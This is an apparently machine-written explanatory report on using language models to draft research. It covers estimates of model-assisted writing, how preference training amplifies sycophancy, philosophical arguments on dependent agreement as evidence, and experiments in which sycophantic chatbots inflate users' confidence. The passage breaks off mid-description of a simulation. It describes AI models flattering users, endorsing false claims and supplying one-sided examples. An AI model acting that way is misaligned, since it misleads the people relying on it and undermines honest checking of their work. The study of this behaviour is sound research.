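# Drafting Research with a Language Model: Why Its Agreement Is Not Evidence, What to Check and What to Disclose

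## Writing research with a language model, and what counts as evidence

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next. Its developers then train it further to answer requests in ways that people rate well. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Researchers use these systems to polish their English, find literature and write code, and increasingly to develop arguments and draft papers.

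A language model that helps a researcher write up a thesis will often also produce text that agrees with the thesis and offers well-written arguments for it. Whether that text gives her any reason to believe the thesis depends on how the model came to produce it.

### How common model-assisted writing is

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates that 77% of biomedical papers from 2025, and 89% of those from December of that year, contain some text written with the help of a large language model (LLM). The estimates come from about 1.2 million English-language papers in PubMed Central, an open archive of biomedical articles run by the US National Library of Medicine.

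Holzwarth and her colleagues estimated the share of abstracts written with a model's help from word frequencies, rather than by classifying papers one by one. Models overuse certain ordinary words, such as *these*, *potential* and *delves*, and the team had a list of 379 of them from earlier work. They fitted a straight line to each word's frequency from 2018 to 2022, before chat models were in wide use, and extended it to 2025 to estimate how often people would have used the word without a model. In December 2025 *these* appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an extrapolated 33%. Let s be the share of abstracts that had a model's help, and assume that all of those contained the word. Then 0.50 = (1 − s) × 0.33 + s, so s = 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25%. Since no model uses the word every time, 25% is a lower bound. The team raised this bound by counting papers that contain at least one word from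 a larger set, trying sets of different sizes and keeping the highest result that was statistically stable. With that set, nearly every paper contains at least one of the words, so the assumption is nearly true and they treat the lower bound as the estimate itself. On simulated data the method recovered the true share to within two percentage points.

The simulation cannot check the extrapolation, though. People may have picked up these words from reading model output, which would inflate the estimate, or may now avoid them, which would lower it. A paper also counts if a model edited only one passage. In a Chinese news report on the preprint, *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (王, 2026), Andrew Gray of University College London warns that detection cannot distinguish text a model generated from text it only polished. Other researchers in the report caution that the sample may not represent the whole literature.

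Other methods give much lower numbers. *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026), a notice from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, reports that Richard She ran a detector over thousands of biomedical articles and found that 12.4% of those from 2025 had at least one passage it classed as AI-written. Undark's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?* cites a spring 2024 *Nature* survey of 5,000 academics, in which 28% said they had used AI to edit their papers and only around 8% to write a first draft. Both shares have probably risen since. The 77% and 12.4% figures are consistent if light editing is now normal and wholesale drafting is still a minority practice, but neither method measures that split directly.

 

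Authors also use models more in some parts of a paper than in others. Holzwarth and colleagues compared random passages of equal length from December 2025 and found traces of a model in 68% of those from Discussion sections, where authors interpret their results, and in 32% of those from Methods sections. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, found a related shift in the abstracts of engineering articles. Words that soften a claim, such as *may*, fell 13% below their earlier trend, while words that strengthen one, such as *clearly*, rose 20% above it. His study is descriptive and cannot show that models caused the change, but firmer wording without firmer results would be a concern.

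### How training favours agreeable answers

A model writes a reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The resulting sentences are often true, because true sentences are often probable, and many current products improve the odds by adding web searches or long intermediate reasoning. But the basic procedure has no separate step that checks whether a sentence is true, so a model can write fluently about false claims as well as true ones.

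The further training uses people's ratings, in a process that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) describe in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences as a score, and developers then adjust the language model towards high-scoring answers. If raters favour answers that side with the user, those answers will score higher. To test whether raters do this, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 23 features in 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though people also tended to prefer truthful answers.

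Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what the training does with such a lean. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on ratings.) In the idealised case, each possible reply changes in probability according to its score r:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × r)

where β stands for how hard the training pushes. Some invented numbers show the effect. A user states something false, and before this training the model would go along with it in 30% of replies and correct it in 70%. If every agreeing reply scores half a point higher than every correcting one, and β is 2, the agreeing replies gain a factor of e, about 2.7, and their share rises from 30% to 54%. If the correcting replies score half a point higher, the share falls to 14%.

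So the same training can reduce the fault or make it worse, depending on the sign of the gap. Shapira and colleagues measured the gap using factual questions in which the user stated a wrong belief. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The team then sampled several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, agreement with the error rose on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the others.

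Their formula has another consequence that matters for research. The shift also depends on how divided the model's replies were to begin with, and it nearly vanishes where almost all of them already went one way. A user who misstates the boiling point of water is fairly safe. A new thesis is a different matter, since the training text seldom settles it and both verdicts are plausible continuations. (That is an inference from the formula; the experiments used questions with known answers.)

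Human ratings give only mixed support to the idea that models learned flattery from raters who like it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked three sets of human ratings to see whether raters preferred the more agreeable answer in each comparison. The more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but ties were the most common result. The preference for agreeable answers was often largest where the user was right, so agreement was correct. Where the user made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim, the preference ran in opposite directions in different sets.

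Pressure to agree can come from model raters as well as human ones. Developers also have models rate answers against written criteria, and when Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write criteria for "supportiveness", the criteria rewarded answers that validate the user's views. The team picked 20 sets of such criteria that seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement and trained a small model on them. Its rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher than after training on opposite criteria.

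A larger failure occurred in a commercial product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the update because it was too flattering. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes this to too much weight on short-term feedback. In a fuller account, OpenAI named several changes that may have combined to cause it, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Willison (2025) highlighted the company's statement that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal.

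### Why the author's opinion shapes the reply

A model computes each token from all the text before it, so a researcher's opinion is part of the input along with her question. She need not state it outright. Shapira and colleagues count a stance as present when the wording of a question implies it or when it has built up over earlier turns. Even a tentative opinion can matter. When Sharma and colleagues tested five models from 2023, a user who suggested a wrong answer while saying they were really unsure lowered accuracy by up to 27% in the worst-affected model.

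The same team also asked language models to comment on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, sometimes adding that the user had written the text or liked it. These additions made the comments on the same text more positive, and saying that the user disliked it made them less positive. An author does something similar when she pastes in her own draft and asks for an opinion.

Researchers may not see much of the input a model receives. Avi Staiman and Hong Zhou explain on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, that many products add saved memories, custom instructions, past conversations and project files to the user's request instead of retraining the model for each user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested one kind of added text by placing a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before a question written for that user. Inappropriate agreement rose in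 all 14 models tested, by 7 percentage points on average, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Because the users were invented, these figures show how sensitive the models are to such profiles, but do not estimate how often real researchers encounter the problem.

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to fit its answers to what the user believes or wants to hear. A sycophantic answer can still be correct, as when the user is right, but it is less useful as a check on the user's work.

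### Three roles for a model, and an invented case

A researcher can use a language model as a writing aid, use it as a source of judgements, or study the model itself. When the model is a writing aid, the author is responsible for checking that its sentences are accurate and say what she means. When it is a source of judgements, such as that a thesis is plausible or a study is weak, those judgements are useful only if they tend to differ between true and false claims. When it is the object of study, its output is data, and the usual questions apply about how the researcher collected it, how much there is, and what it measures.

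Language models can be both assistants and subjects in the same study. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of sycophancy in 106 models, includes a note that Claude models helped to run the tests, build the analysis and draft the text, and that several Claude models were also among the subjects. The author personally handled the research questions and the interpretation, which is one way to separate the researcher's role from the models' roles.

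This report uses one invented case throughout. A researcher believes that a chat model is more likely to be wrong when it says it is unsure. She explains this to a chat model and asks what it thinks. The model replies that she is right and explains why in three good paragraphs. It says that hard questions leave it with several competing answers, which lead to hedged wording, so users could treat the hedge as a warning. She finds this convincing and asks the model to draft the discussion section of her paper, which it does.

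The model's statement that she is right is agreement. The three paragraphs are elaboration, meaning the reasons, mechanisms, examples and implications that a model writes for a thesis somebody has given it. Their polish is fluency. A sentence such as "my hedged answers are less reliable" may do very well as a line in the draft, but as a judgement it needs checking, even though it comes from the system that the thesis is about. As data, it is one example of what this model writes when someone with a known opinion asks about its hedging, and it contains no count of the model's errors.

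Her thesis may well be true. It compares the share of wrong answers among those the model flags as uncertain with the share among the rest, and she has not yet measured either.

### Evidence as a ratio

An observation supports a claim when it is more probable if the claim is true than if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio measures this support by dividing the probability of the observation if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the observation is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 means it is evidence against the claim.

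Suppose someone waiting for a parcel thinks there is a 20% chance that the courier is at the door, and then hears the dog bark. This dog barks 90% of the time when a courier is there and 10% of the time when nobody is, a ratio of 9. A second dog also barks at passing cars, so it barks 90% of the time with a courier and 75% of the time without one. It barks just as reliably for a courier, but the ratio is only 1.2.

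Bayes' rule says how far each bark should move the listener's opinion. Write H for the claim and E for the observation. The probability of H given E is P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), and the same formula holds for not-H. Dividing one by the other removes P(E) and leaves the odds form:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. A bark from the discerning dog raises those odds to 9 to 4, or 69%, while a bark from the excitable one raises them only to 1.2 to 4, or 23%. Each further observation multiplies the odds again by its own ratio, which depends on what the listener already knows, so a second bark from the same dog a moment later adds almost nothing.

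For the researcher, E is the model's agreement. She needs to know how often the model would agree if her thesis were true, and how often it would agree if her thesis were false and she asked in the same way. If the second rate is as high as the first, the model is what the philosopher Alvin Goldman called a non-discriminating reflector, and its agreement does not change her odds, however high the first rate is.

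She could also count the model's errors. Suppose she asked it 500 factual questions with known answers, and it hedged on 100 of them. If it got 40 of those 100 wrong and 60 of the other 400, its error rates would be 40% and 15%. That difference would be very improbable if hedging had nothing to do with error, but unsurprising if her thesis were true. Equal error rates would be evidence against her thesis.

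## What a model's agreement with a thesis is worth

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered a version of the researcher's problem when he asked how a layperson should choose between two experts who contradict each other on a subject she cannot judge herself. He thought that counting how many other experts take each side could go badly wrong. One of his cases is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Hearing a claim from the guru and a thousand such followers gives the layperson no more reason to believe it than hearing it from the guru alone. Similarly, someone who hears a rumour from four people, all of whom repeat it without checking, should give it no more credit after the fourth telling than after the first.

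### Goldman's argument

The argument starts from the rule that evidence should move a person's odds by its likelihood ratio. Let X(H) stand for "X believes H". On learning that X believes H, a listener multiplies her odds by

P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not-H)

If she learns that Y believes H as well, her evidence is the pair of beliefs, and the multiplier becomes

P(X(H) and Y(H) | H) / P(X(H) and Y(H) | not-H)

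The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the one. So the multiplier for the pair splits into two fractions:

[P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not-H)] × [P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) and not-H)]

The left fraction is what X's opinion is worth alone, and the right fraction is what Y's agreement adds to it. If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities in the right fraction are 1, so the fraction equals 1 and the listener has no more evidence than she had after hearing X.

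Blindness isn't necessary for this result. Goldman pointed out that Y might follow X only 80% of the time, or 40%, and the terms would still cancel as long as the percentage is the same whether H is true or false. This is his non-discriminating reflector. A reflector at 40% would look rather independent-minded, since it declines to go along more often than not, and its agreement would still be worth nothing. Y's agreement adds something only when

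P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) > P(Y(H) | X(H) and not-H)

and, Goldman added, the listener needs some reason to believe that this inequality holds. He described two ways she could have one. Y may have reached H without going through X at all, as a separate eyewitness or a separate experiment would. Or Y may have listened to X's reasons, thought of objections that X had missed, and found that they fail. Either way, Y was in a position to catch X's mistake if there was one.

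Now let the researcher be X and the model Y. She differs from Goldman's listener in that she is X herself, and learns nothing from the news that she believes her own thesis. The left fraction drops out, and the right one is all she gets from asking. (A reader of her paper is closer to Goldman's listener. Told that the author and a chat model both find the thesis convincing, the reader needs both fractions.)

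### Agreement and disagreement with numbers

Suppose a model agrees with 90% of the true theses that authors show it and 85% of the false ones. The likelihood ratio for agreement is 0.90 / 0.85, or 1.06, so a researcher who gave her thesis a 50% chance of being true should move to about 51% if the model agrees. If it disagrees, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.15, or 0.67, and she should drop to 40%.

Both results come from the same five-point gap. It matters little for agreement, because 90% is only slightly more than 85%, but it matters more for disagreement, because 10% is a good deal less than 15%. If half of the theses are true, the model agrees 87.5% of the time, which raises the researcher's confidence by 1.4 points, and disagrees 12.5% of the time, which lowers it by 10. Weighted by how often each occurs, these changes average out to zero. They have to, because if she could expect in advance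 that asking the model would raise her confidence, she should have raised it already.

| Agrees with true theses | Agrees with false theses | 50% becomes, if it agrees | 50% becomes, if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 85% | 51% | 40% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |

All four invented sources agree with true theses at the same rate. The last one is useful because it rarely agrees with false ones. No source can agree with more than 100% of true theses, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the rate of agreement with false theses. If a source agrees with 85% of false theses, the limit is 1.18, and its agreement could raise a 50% probability that a thesis is true to 54% at most.

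The drop to 40% assumes that the model disagrees more often with false theses than with true ones. If its rare disagreements have another cause, such as an instruction to criticise whatever it reads, they may be as uninformative as its agreement.

### Whether the premises hold for a model

Goldman wrote about people's beliefs, and whether a model has beliefs is disputed. The argument still holds if we replace "Y believes H" with "the model's reply endorses H", since that event also has some probability in each case. The splitting of the multiplier is a theorem of probability, so there is little to dispute in it.

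A model's agreement is worth nothing as evidence only if the model agrees equally often with true and false theses. Whether it does is an empirical question, and for a real model the assumption is surely false in general. Most models would object to the claim that antibiotics cure colds, whoever made it. In practice, the value of agreement depends on how close the two rates are for theses like the researcher's, which the existing literature has not settled.

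A model's occasional disagreement does not show that it agrees more often with true theses than with false ones. The philosopher Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, imagines a student, Chad, who rolls a die before each question in a logic exam. He copies his neighbour Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. If Beth is good at logic, Chad is right more often than not, and nobody can predict his answer with certainty. But anyone who has already seen Beth's answer learns from Chad's only whether he rolled a six. Chat models pick their tokens partly at random, so some of the variation in their verdicts may also come from chance.

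The listener also needs a reason to believe the inequality. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a listener who knows nothing to the contrary may assume that one expert's opinion makes no difference to another's, and so may go by the number of experts who agree. Goldman replied that people in one field so often share a common influence that this is a poor default. The researcher is in a worse position than someone with no information, because she knows that her opinion was in the model's input. Another of Goldman's examples fits her better. A driver resting with her eyes closed hears a stranger describe the passing cars, and she reasonably believes him until she opens her eyes and sees that he is wearing a blindfold.

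### Coady's objection

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the principle that a follower's agreement adds no evidence, and says Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an "illegitimate assumption". As Alves and Posselt reconstruct the objection in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Goldman assumes that the probability of a hypothesis doesn't change when the listener learns that a follower agrees with it. Coady thinks Goldman isn't entitled to assume this, because followers may be good judges of whom to follow. His example is a weather forecaster whose predictions other people repeat. They may know no meteorology, but they know his record, so a newcomer who sees sensible people relying on him has more reason to expect the cold day he predicts.

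Coady seems right about the forecaster, but Goldman's formula can accommodate the case. Suppose the newcomer thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be good, and right 90% of the time, or useless, and right 50% of the time. If cold and mild weather were equally likely beforehand, she should be 70% confident in his forecast before hearing from the neighbours. Now suppose the neighbours repeat a good forecaster's predictions 90% of the time and a useless one's 30% of the time. If they repeat this forecast, her confidence should rise to 80%. Although the neighbours never look at the sky, they are more likely to repeat a good forecaster's predictions, which are more likely to be true. Given what she knows, she should therefore expect them to repeat 69% of true forecasts and 40% of false ones. This satisfies Goldman's inequality, so the neighbours are not non-discriminating reflectors.

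The mathematics still holds, but a witness who copies without checking isn't necessarily worthless, because their copying can carry information about the person copied. A model's agreement could give the researcher such information only if it reflected something about her reliability that she doesn't already know, and usually the model has only what she typed or what the product saved from earlier chats. Models do respond to information about reliability. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) varied the source of a claim and the source's stated reliability in the prompt, and found that models ranked sources in the same order before and after chat training. But if a model defers to the researcher because she introduced herself as a specialist, she has learnt nothing about her expertise.

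### Lackey's objection and Barnett's reply

In 2013, Jennifer Lackey went further and argued that a belief can add support even if it depends completely on someone else's. She distinguished two kinds of dependence. In autonomous dependence, a person assesses her source's reliability, watches for reasons to doubt it and compares the claim with what else she knows. In non-autonomous dependence, she simply repeats what she heard. Alves and Posselt illustrate this with a dispute over whether a pizza contains gluten. Catarina's test finds gluten and Daniel's finds none. Abigail, also an expert, runs no test but accepts Catarina's report because she knows Catarina's work and the report fits her own background knowledge. For Lackey, Abigail's agreement strengthens the case for gluten. Lackey agrees with Goldman that someone who merely parrots a claim adds nothing, but her explanation is that such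 a person does not form beliefs rationally.

Barnett defends the older view by changing the definition of dependence. He says one opinion depends completely on another when somebody who knows the set-up could predict the first with certainty from the second. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer and then checks it, with an even chance of catching any mistake. His agreement wasn't certain in advance, so it counts as evidence. If Beth is right five times in six and Chad never spoils a correct answer, he is twice as likely to agree when she is right as when she is wrong, and his agreement raises an onlooker's confidence in her answer from 83% to 91%. But if Chad always keeps the copied answer, his agreement is no evidence, however carefully he seems to check. Similarly, Abigail's favourable assessment of Catarina is evidence, but the agreement that follows from it adds nothing for a listener who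 already knows about the assessment.

Judgments can be dependent in this sense without anyone copying. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, using a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. They all say the chicken is male. Dawn uses a different method, also right 90% of the time, and says it is female. An onlooker should be 50% confident that it is male, because the millions were bound to agree and so count as one judge. A thousand runs of the same model on the same prompt would be fairly close to this case.

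The part of Lackey's case that survives is her point about real checking, which gives the researcher a question to ask herself before she sends the prompt. If her thesis were false, how surprised would she be to see the model endorse it? If she would not be very surprised, the endorsement is weak evidence that she is right. She has to suppose that the thesis is false because, if she were confident it was true, she would expect even a perfectly accurate source to agree with her.

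### The model has read more than the author

A guru's follower knows only what the guru says, whereas a model is trained on more text about almost any subject than a researcher could read in her life, so it seems odd to call the model an echo. This objection has some force, because a model might be able to test her reasons against counterarguments she has never met, as Goldman's critical colleague does.

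But a model can have the relevant knowledge and still give an answer that does not reflect it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines factual questions that a model answers correctly on their own but incorrectly after the user states a wrong opinion. A model processes a prompt through a series of layers. The researchers found that the opinion enters the internal representation at the end of the prompt several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and then biases the retrieval. So in these cases the model does not first reach the right answer and then reword it to be polite. Because the study deliberately used questions on which the opinion changes the model's answer, it shows how this happens but provides little evidence of how often.

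*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* gives some evidence that the effect extends to questions on which the model has a firm answer. When a user objected to an answer and named an alternative, most of the chat-trained models in the study gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

A model's wide reading also raises a problem of double counting. In another of Barnett's cases, Dawn polls three friends who work independently and adopts the majority answer. She may be more reliable than any of them, but her answer adds no evidence for someone who has already seen all three of theirs. Likewise, a model's agreement adds nothing if it is based on ten papers the researcher has already weighed. If the model is drawing on papers she hasn't read, those papers are the new evidence, and she can ask which they are and read them.

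In *Value of independence between experts*, Wright distinguishes deciding for oneself from having a different perspective. He argues that both are valuable in a group because they bring in more varied criticism, which makes a mistaken consensus less likely. A model could well supply perspectives the researcher lacks, but on Wright's account the benefit comes through the criticism, and the three paragraphs she received about hedging contained none.

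### How much current models give way

Many of the sycophancy figures in circulation are old. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) summarises a study called SycEval, which found sycophantic behaviour in 58% of interactions with versions of GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Those models are several generations behind, and the 58% includes cases in which the user was right and the model corrected its answer. The study is still relevant to researchers because objections that came with citations were the most likely to move a model from a right answer to a wrong one, and academics tend to supply citations.

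*Pander Score* (2026) measures how far a model's stated confidence in a proposition moves with the stance implied by the user's prompt. Among the flagship models of June 2026, scores in ordinary conversation ranged from essentially zero for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to +28 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Sycophancy in conversation therefore varies widely between models. But when the prompt was an instruction, all 18 models became much more likely to go along with claims they would have resisted in conversation. The researcher asked the model what it thought of her thesis and then told it to write her discussion section. The lack of objections in the draft should reassure her even less than the friendly reply did.

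A score near zero is good news, but it doesn't by itself make the model's agreement evidence. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is also unaffected by anyone's hopes about the temperature. The model's verdicts must also differ between true and false theses like the researcher's.

A model would also probably start out uncertain about a new thesis. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested how uncertain answers change when the user states a wrong belief. With reasoning mode on, 56.1% of Qwen's initially uncertain answers and 39.8% of Doubao's changed to the user's wrong answer. These figures cover only false claims, but they are enough to calculate the upper limit described above. If Qwen had accepted every correct belief from the same starting point, its agreement would have had a likelihood ratio of 1.78, enough to raise the probability that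 a belief is correct from 50% to 64%. For Doubao, the limit is 2.5, which would raise it to about 72%. The true ratios are probably lower, and those for research theses could differ in either direction because the study used search-engine questions.

How the user puts the case matters too. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested 13 assistants on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, and the median rate of sycophancy rose from 50% under direct questioning to 79% when the simulated user argued for a position. It would be unwise to compare this 50% with SycEval's 58%, because researchers measure sycophancy in different ways. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five such ways and noted that existing work does not check whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

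### When it is rational for a model to shift

*THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy as a change of answer caused by the user stating a belief, so agreement doesn't count if the model would have given the same answer anyway. The definition is clear, but it also covers reasonable changes of mind, such as revising an estimate after hearing a colleague's opinion.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate sycophancy from the use of an opinion as information. They asked models for probabilities on questions without a certain answer, such as how a negotiation would end or whether an action was moral. The prompt either contained no opinion, said that a named person believed a particular outcome, or said "I believe" instead. The change from no opinion to the named person's opinion shows how the model treats an opinion as information. The team attributes any further change,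 when the same opinion comes from the user, to sycophancy.

They measured the changes in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), so a shift of a given size multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the model's starting estimate. For GPT-4o mini the total shift was 0.398, which would move a 50% estimate to about 60% if the logarithms are natural. Attributing the opinion to anyone at all produced 0.323 of that shift, and attributing it to the user added only 0.075. Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted by 0.152 in total, with 0.069 due to the user. In the smallest Llama model, by contrast, a stranger's opinion had almost no effect, while the user's shifted the log-odds by 1.163, enough to move 50% to 76%. These are small or older models, so the results illustrate the method more than they show how today's flagship models behave.

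The separation isn't perfect. Atwell and colleagues expected some sycophancy in the named-person condition, since a user who mentions only one opinion may be hinting that it is her own. But a real researcher often knows more about her subject than a random named person would, so giving her opinion some extra weight could be justified.

Atwell and colleagues also compared each model's final probability with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's own earlier estimates. The user's opinion generally increased the error when a model had already moved too far on the evidence, and usually reduced it when the model had moved too little. They describe the reduction as being right for the wrong reason.

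*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) also found that models often shifted towards an answer asserted in the prompt, whether or not it was presented as the user's belief. When a seemingly reliable source contradicted the user, they sided with the source more often. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* likewise found deference to claims in the prompt in every base model it tested, before any training on human preferences. Giving way when a user objects was largely absent from base models and appeared in every model after further training. So training for approval can't fully explain why models agree, and some of what people call flattery may be a general tendency to rely on the text in the prompt.

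Even so, the model's agreement is not evidence for the researcher. Suppose a model would assign her thesis a probability of 50% without her opinion, then treats that opinion as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 and reports 75%. The update is correct, but it rests entirely on her opinion, so it gives her no more evidence than flattery would. If she treats the 75% as a second source and multiplies her own odds by 3, she counts her opinion twice.

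### What "cannot count as independent confirmation" means

A model's agreement is not evidence for a researcher's thesis if the model knew her opinion when it answered and she has no good reason to think it would have answered differently had the thesis been false. This agreement gives her no reason to doubt the thesis either, so her confidence should stay roughly where it was. The same answer from the same model could be some evidence if she had asked without revealing which answer she favoured, or had measured how often the model endorses similar claims that are false.

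Other parts of the model's reply can be evidence even though its agreement is not. Goldman distinguished trusting an expert's conclusion because the expert argues impressively from accepting it because you can see for yourself that the premises are true and support it. A researcher can do the second with anything in the reply she can check. If the model mentions a published test of whether hedged answers are wrong more often, she can read the test, and it is worth as much as if she had found it in a library. She should also look for tests that found the opposite, since a model given her opinion may have left them out.

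## How a long conversation with a model raises confidence

One-sided evidence does more harm as a conversation goes on. Suppose the researcher asks the model for a case in which a hedged answer turned out to be wrong, and it supplies a real one. She finds this persuasive, asks for more, and after ten cases feels much surer than she did after one. But she could have collected ten cases even if hedged answers were wrong no more often than confident ones, since models make plenty of errors in both. Hedged answers that were right and confident answers that were wrong bear on her thesis just as much, and she asked for neither.

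The model will probably also repeat its agreement. A single agreement may be very weak evidence (the likelihood ratio in the earlier example was 1.06), and repeats in the same conversation add almost nothing. If she treats ten agreeing replies as independent opinions, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, her confidence will rise from 50% to 98%.

### Examples drawn from the user's own hypothesis

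Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out how one-sided examples affect a user who reasons perfectly but is mistaken about where the examples come from. After seeing some initial data, d₀, she gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). She picks one hypothesis, h*, at random with that probability and tells the chatbot about it. An unbiased chatbot would ignore h* and report data from the world. With enough such data, she would settle on whichever of her hypotheses fits the world best. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws its example d from p(d | h*), so she sees the kind of data she would expect if h* were true. She mistakes this example for data from the world and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

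Averaging over the hypotheses she might pick and the examples she might receive, her new belief in any hypothesis h is

Σ_d { [p(d | h) × p(h | d₀) / Σ_h′ p(d | h′) × p(h′ | d₀)] × Σ_h* p(d | h*) × p(h* | d₀) }

The part in square brackets is Bayes' rule. The last sum is how often the chatbot produces the example d, and it equals the denominator inside the brackets, so the two cancel. The true state of the world does not appear in the calculation, and what remains is Σ_d p(d | h) × p(h | d₀), which equals p(h | d₀), the belief she started with.

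A group's average confidence can stay the same while individuals' confidence changes. In an invented case, a hundred researchers each give a thesis a 60% chance of being true. An example in its favour has a 75% chance of turning up if the thesis is true and a 25% chance if it is false. Sixty researchers name the thesis to the chatbot, and after one example their average confidence in it rises to 70%. The other forty name its opposite, and their average confidence in the thesis falls to 45%. The average over all hundred is still 60%.

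If a researcher keeps naming the thesis when she asks the chatbot for examples, about three in four will favour it. Each favourable example triples her odds that the thesis is true, and each unfavourable one divides them by three, so after six favourable examples and two unfavourable ones she is 99% sure. She would be just as sure if the thesis were false, because the chatbot draws its examples the same way in either case.

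The result about averages depends on users picking a hypothesis at random. It doesn't apply to a researcher writing up a thesis, because she names the same hypothesis every time. If all hundred researchers had named the thesis, their average confidence would have risen from 60% to 70% after one example, though none of them had learned anything about whether the thesis was true.

### The number game

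Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 task. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to discover the rule behind them, which was that all three are even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1-Chat showed them another sequence. Someone who guesses "increases by 2" learns little from 8-10-12, which fits both her guess and the true rule. If she saw 2-8-14, she would learn that her guess is too narrow.

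The five groups had chatbots with different instructions:

| Chatbot | How it chose new sequences | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To fit the rule but not the guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instruction, except to praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | To fit both the rule and the guess | 8.4% |
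| Default | No instruction | 5.9% |

Between the first and last rounds, confidence rose by 5.4 points among people who used the default chatbot and by 9.5 among those who used the confirming one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and by 56.8 with random sequences. Most people who saw random sequences still failed to find the rule, but they became much less confident in their wrong guesses.

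The results on confidence are firmer than those on discovery. Batista and Griffiths predicted that confirming sequences would lead to fewer discoveries than disconfirming ones, but the 5.7-point gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). The default chatbot led to significantly fewer discoveries than the disconfirming one only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). The large gap between the default chatbot and the random sequences was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but that comparison was exploratory.

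Dropout was also uneven, with a final confidence rating missing for 16.1% of the random group and 1.8% of the confirming group. This probably doesn't explain the gap in discoveries. Even if 16.1% of the random group had also been missing from the discovery count, and all of them would have failed, the group's discovery rate would still be about 25%.

A bigger reservation is that a three-round number puzzle is very different from research. The experiment also doesn't show why the default chatbot's sequences were so unhelpful. The chatbot may have been fitting them to the participant's guess, or it may have given sequences like 8-10-12 because they are obvious examples to show after 2-4-6.

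### A simulated conversation of a hundred rounds

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated much longer conversations. They wanted to know whether a user has to reason badly to become certain of outlandish things after long chats, as some people have. In their simulation, a user and a chatbot discuss a yes-or-no question, and each round has four steps.

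1. The user states an opinion, choosing each side in proportion to how strongly she believes it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts from the world. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot makes one report. With probability π, it picks whatever report will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, true or not. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
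4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the report was an honest random pick.

The user starts at 50% confidence. The team ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and counted how often she became 99% sure of the wrong answer within 100 rounds.

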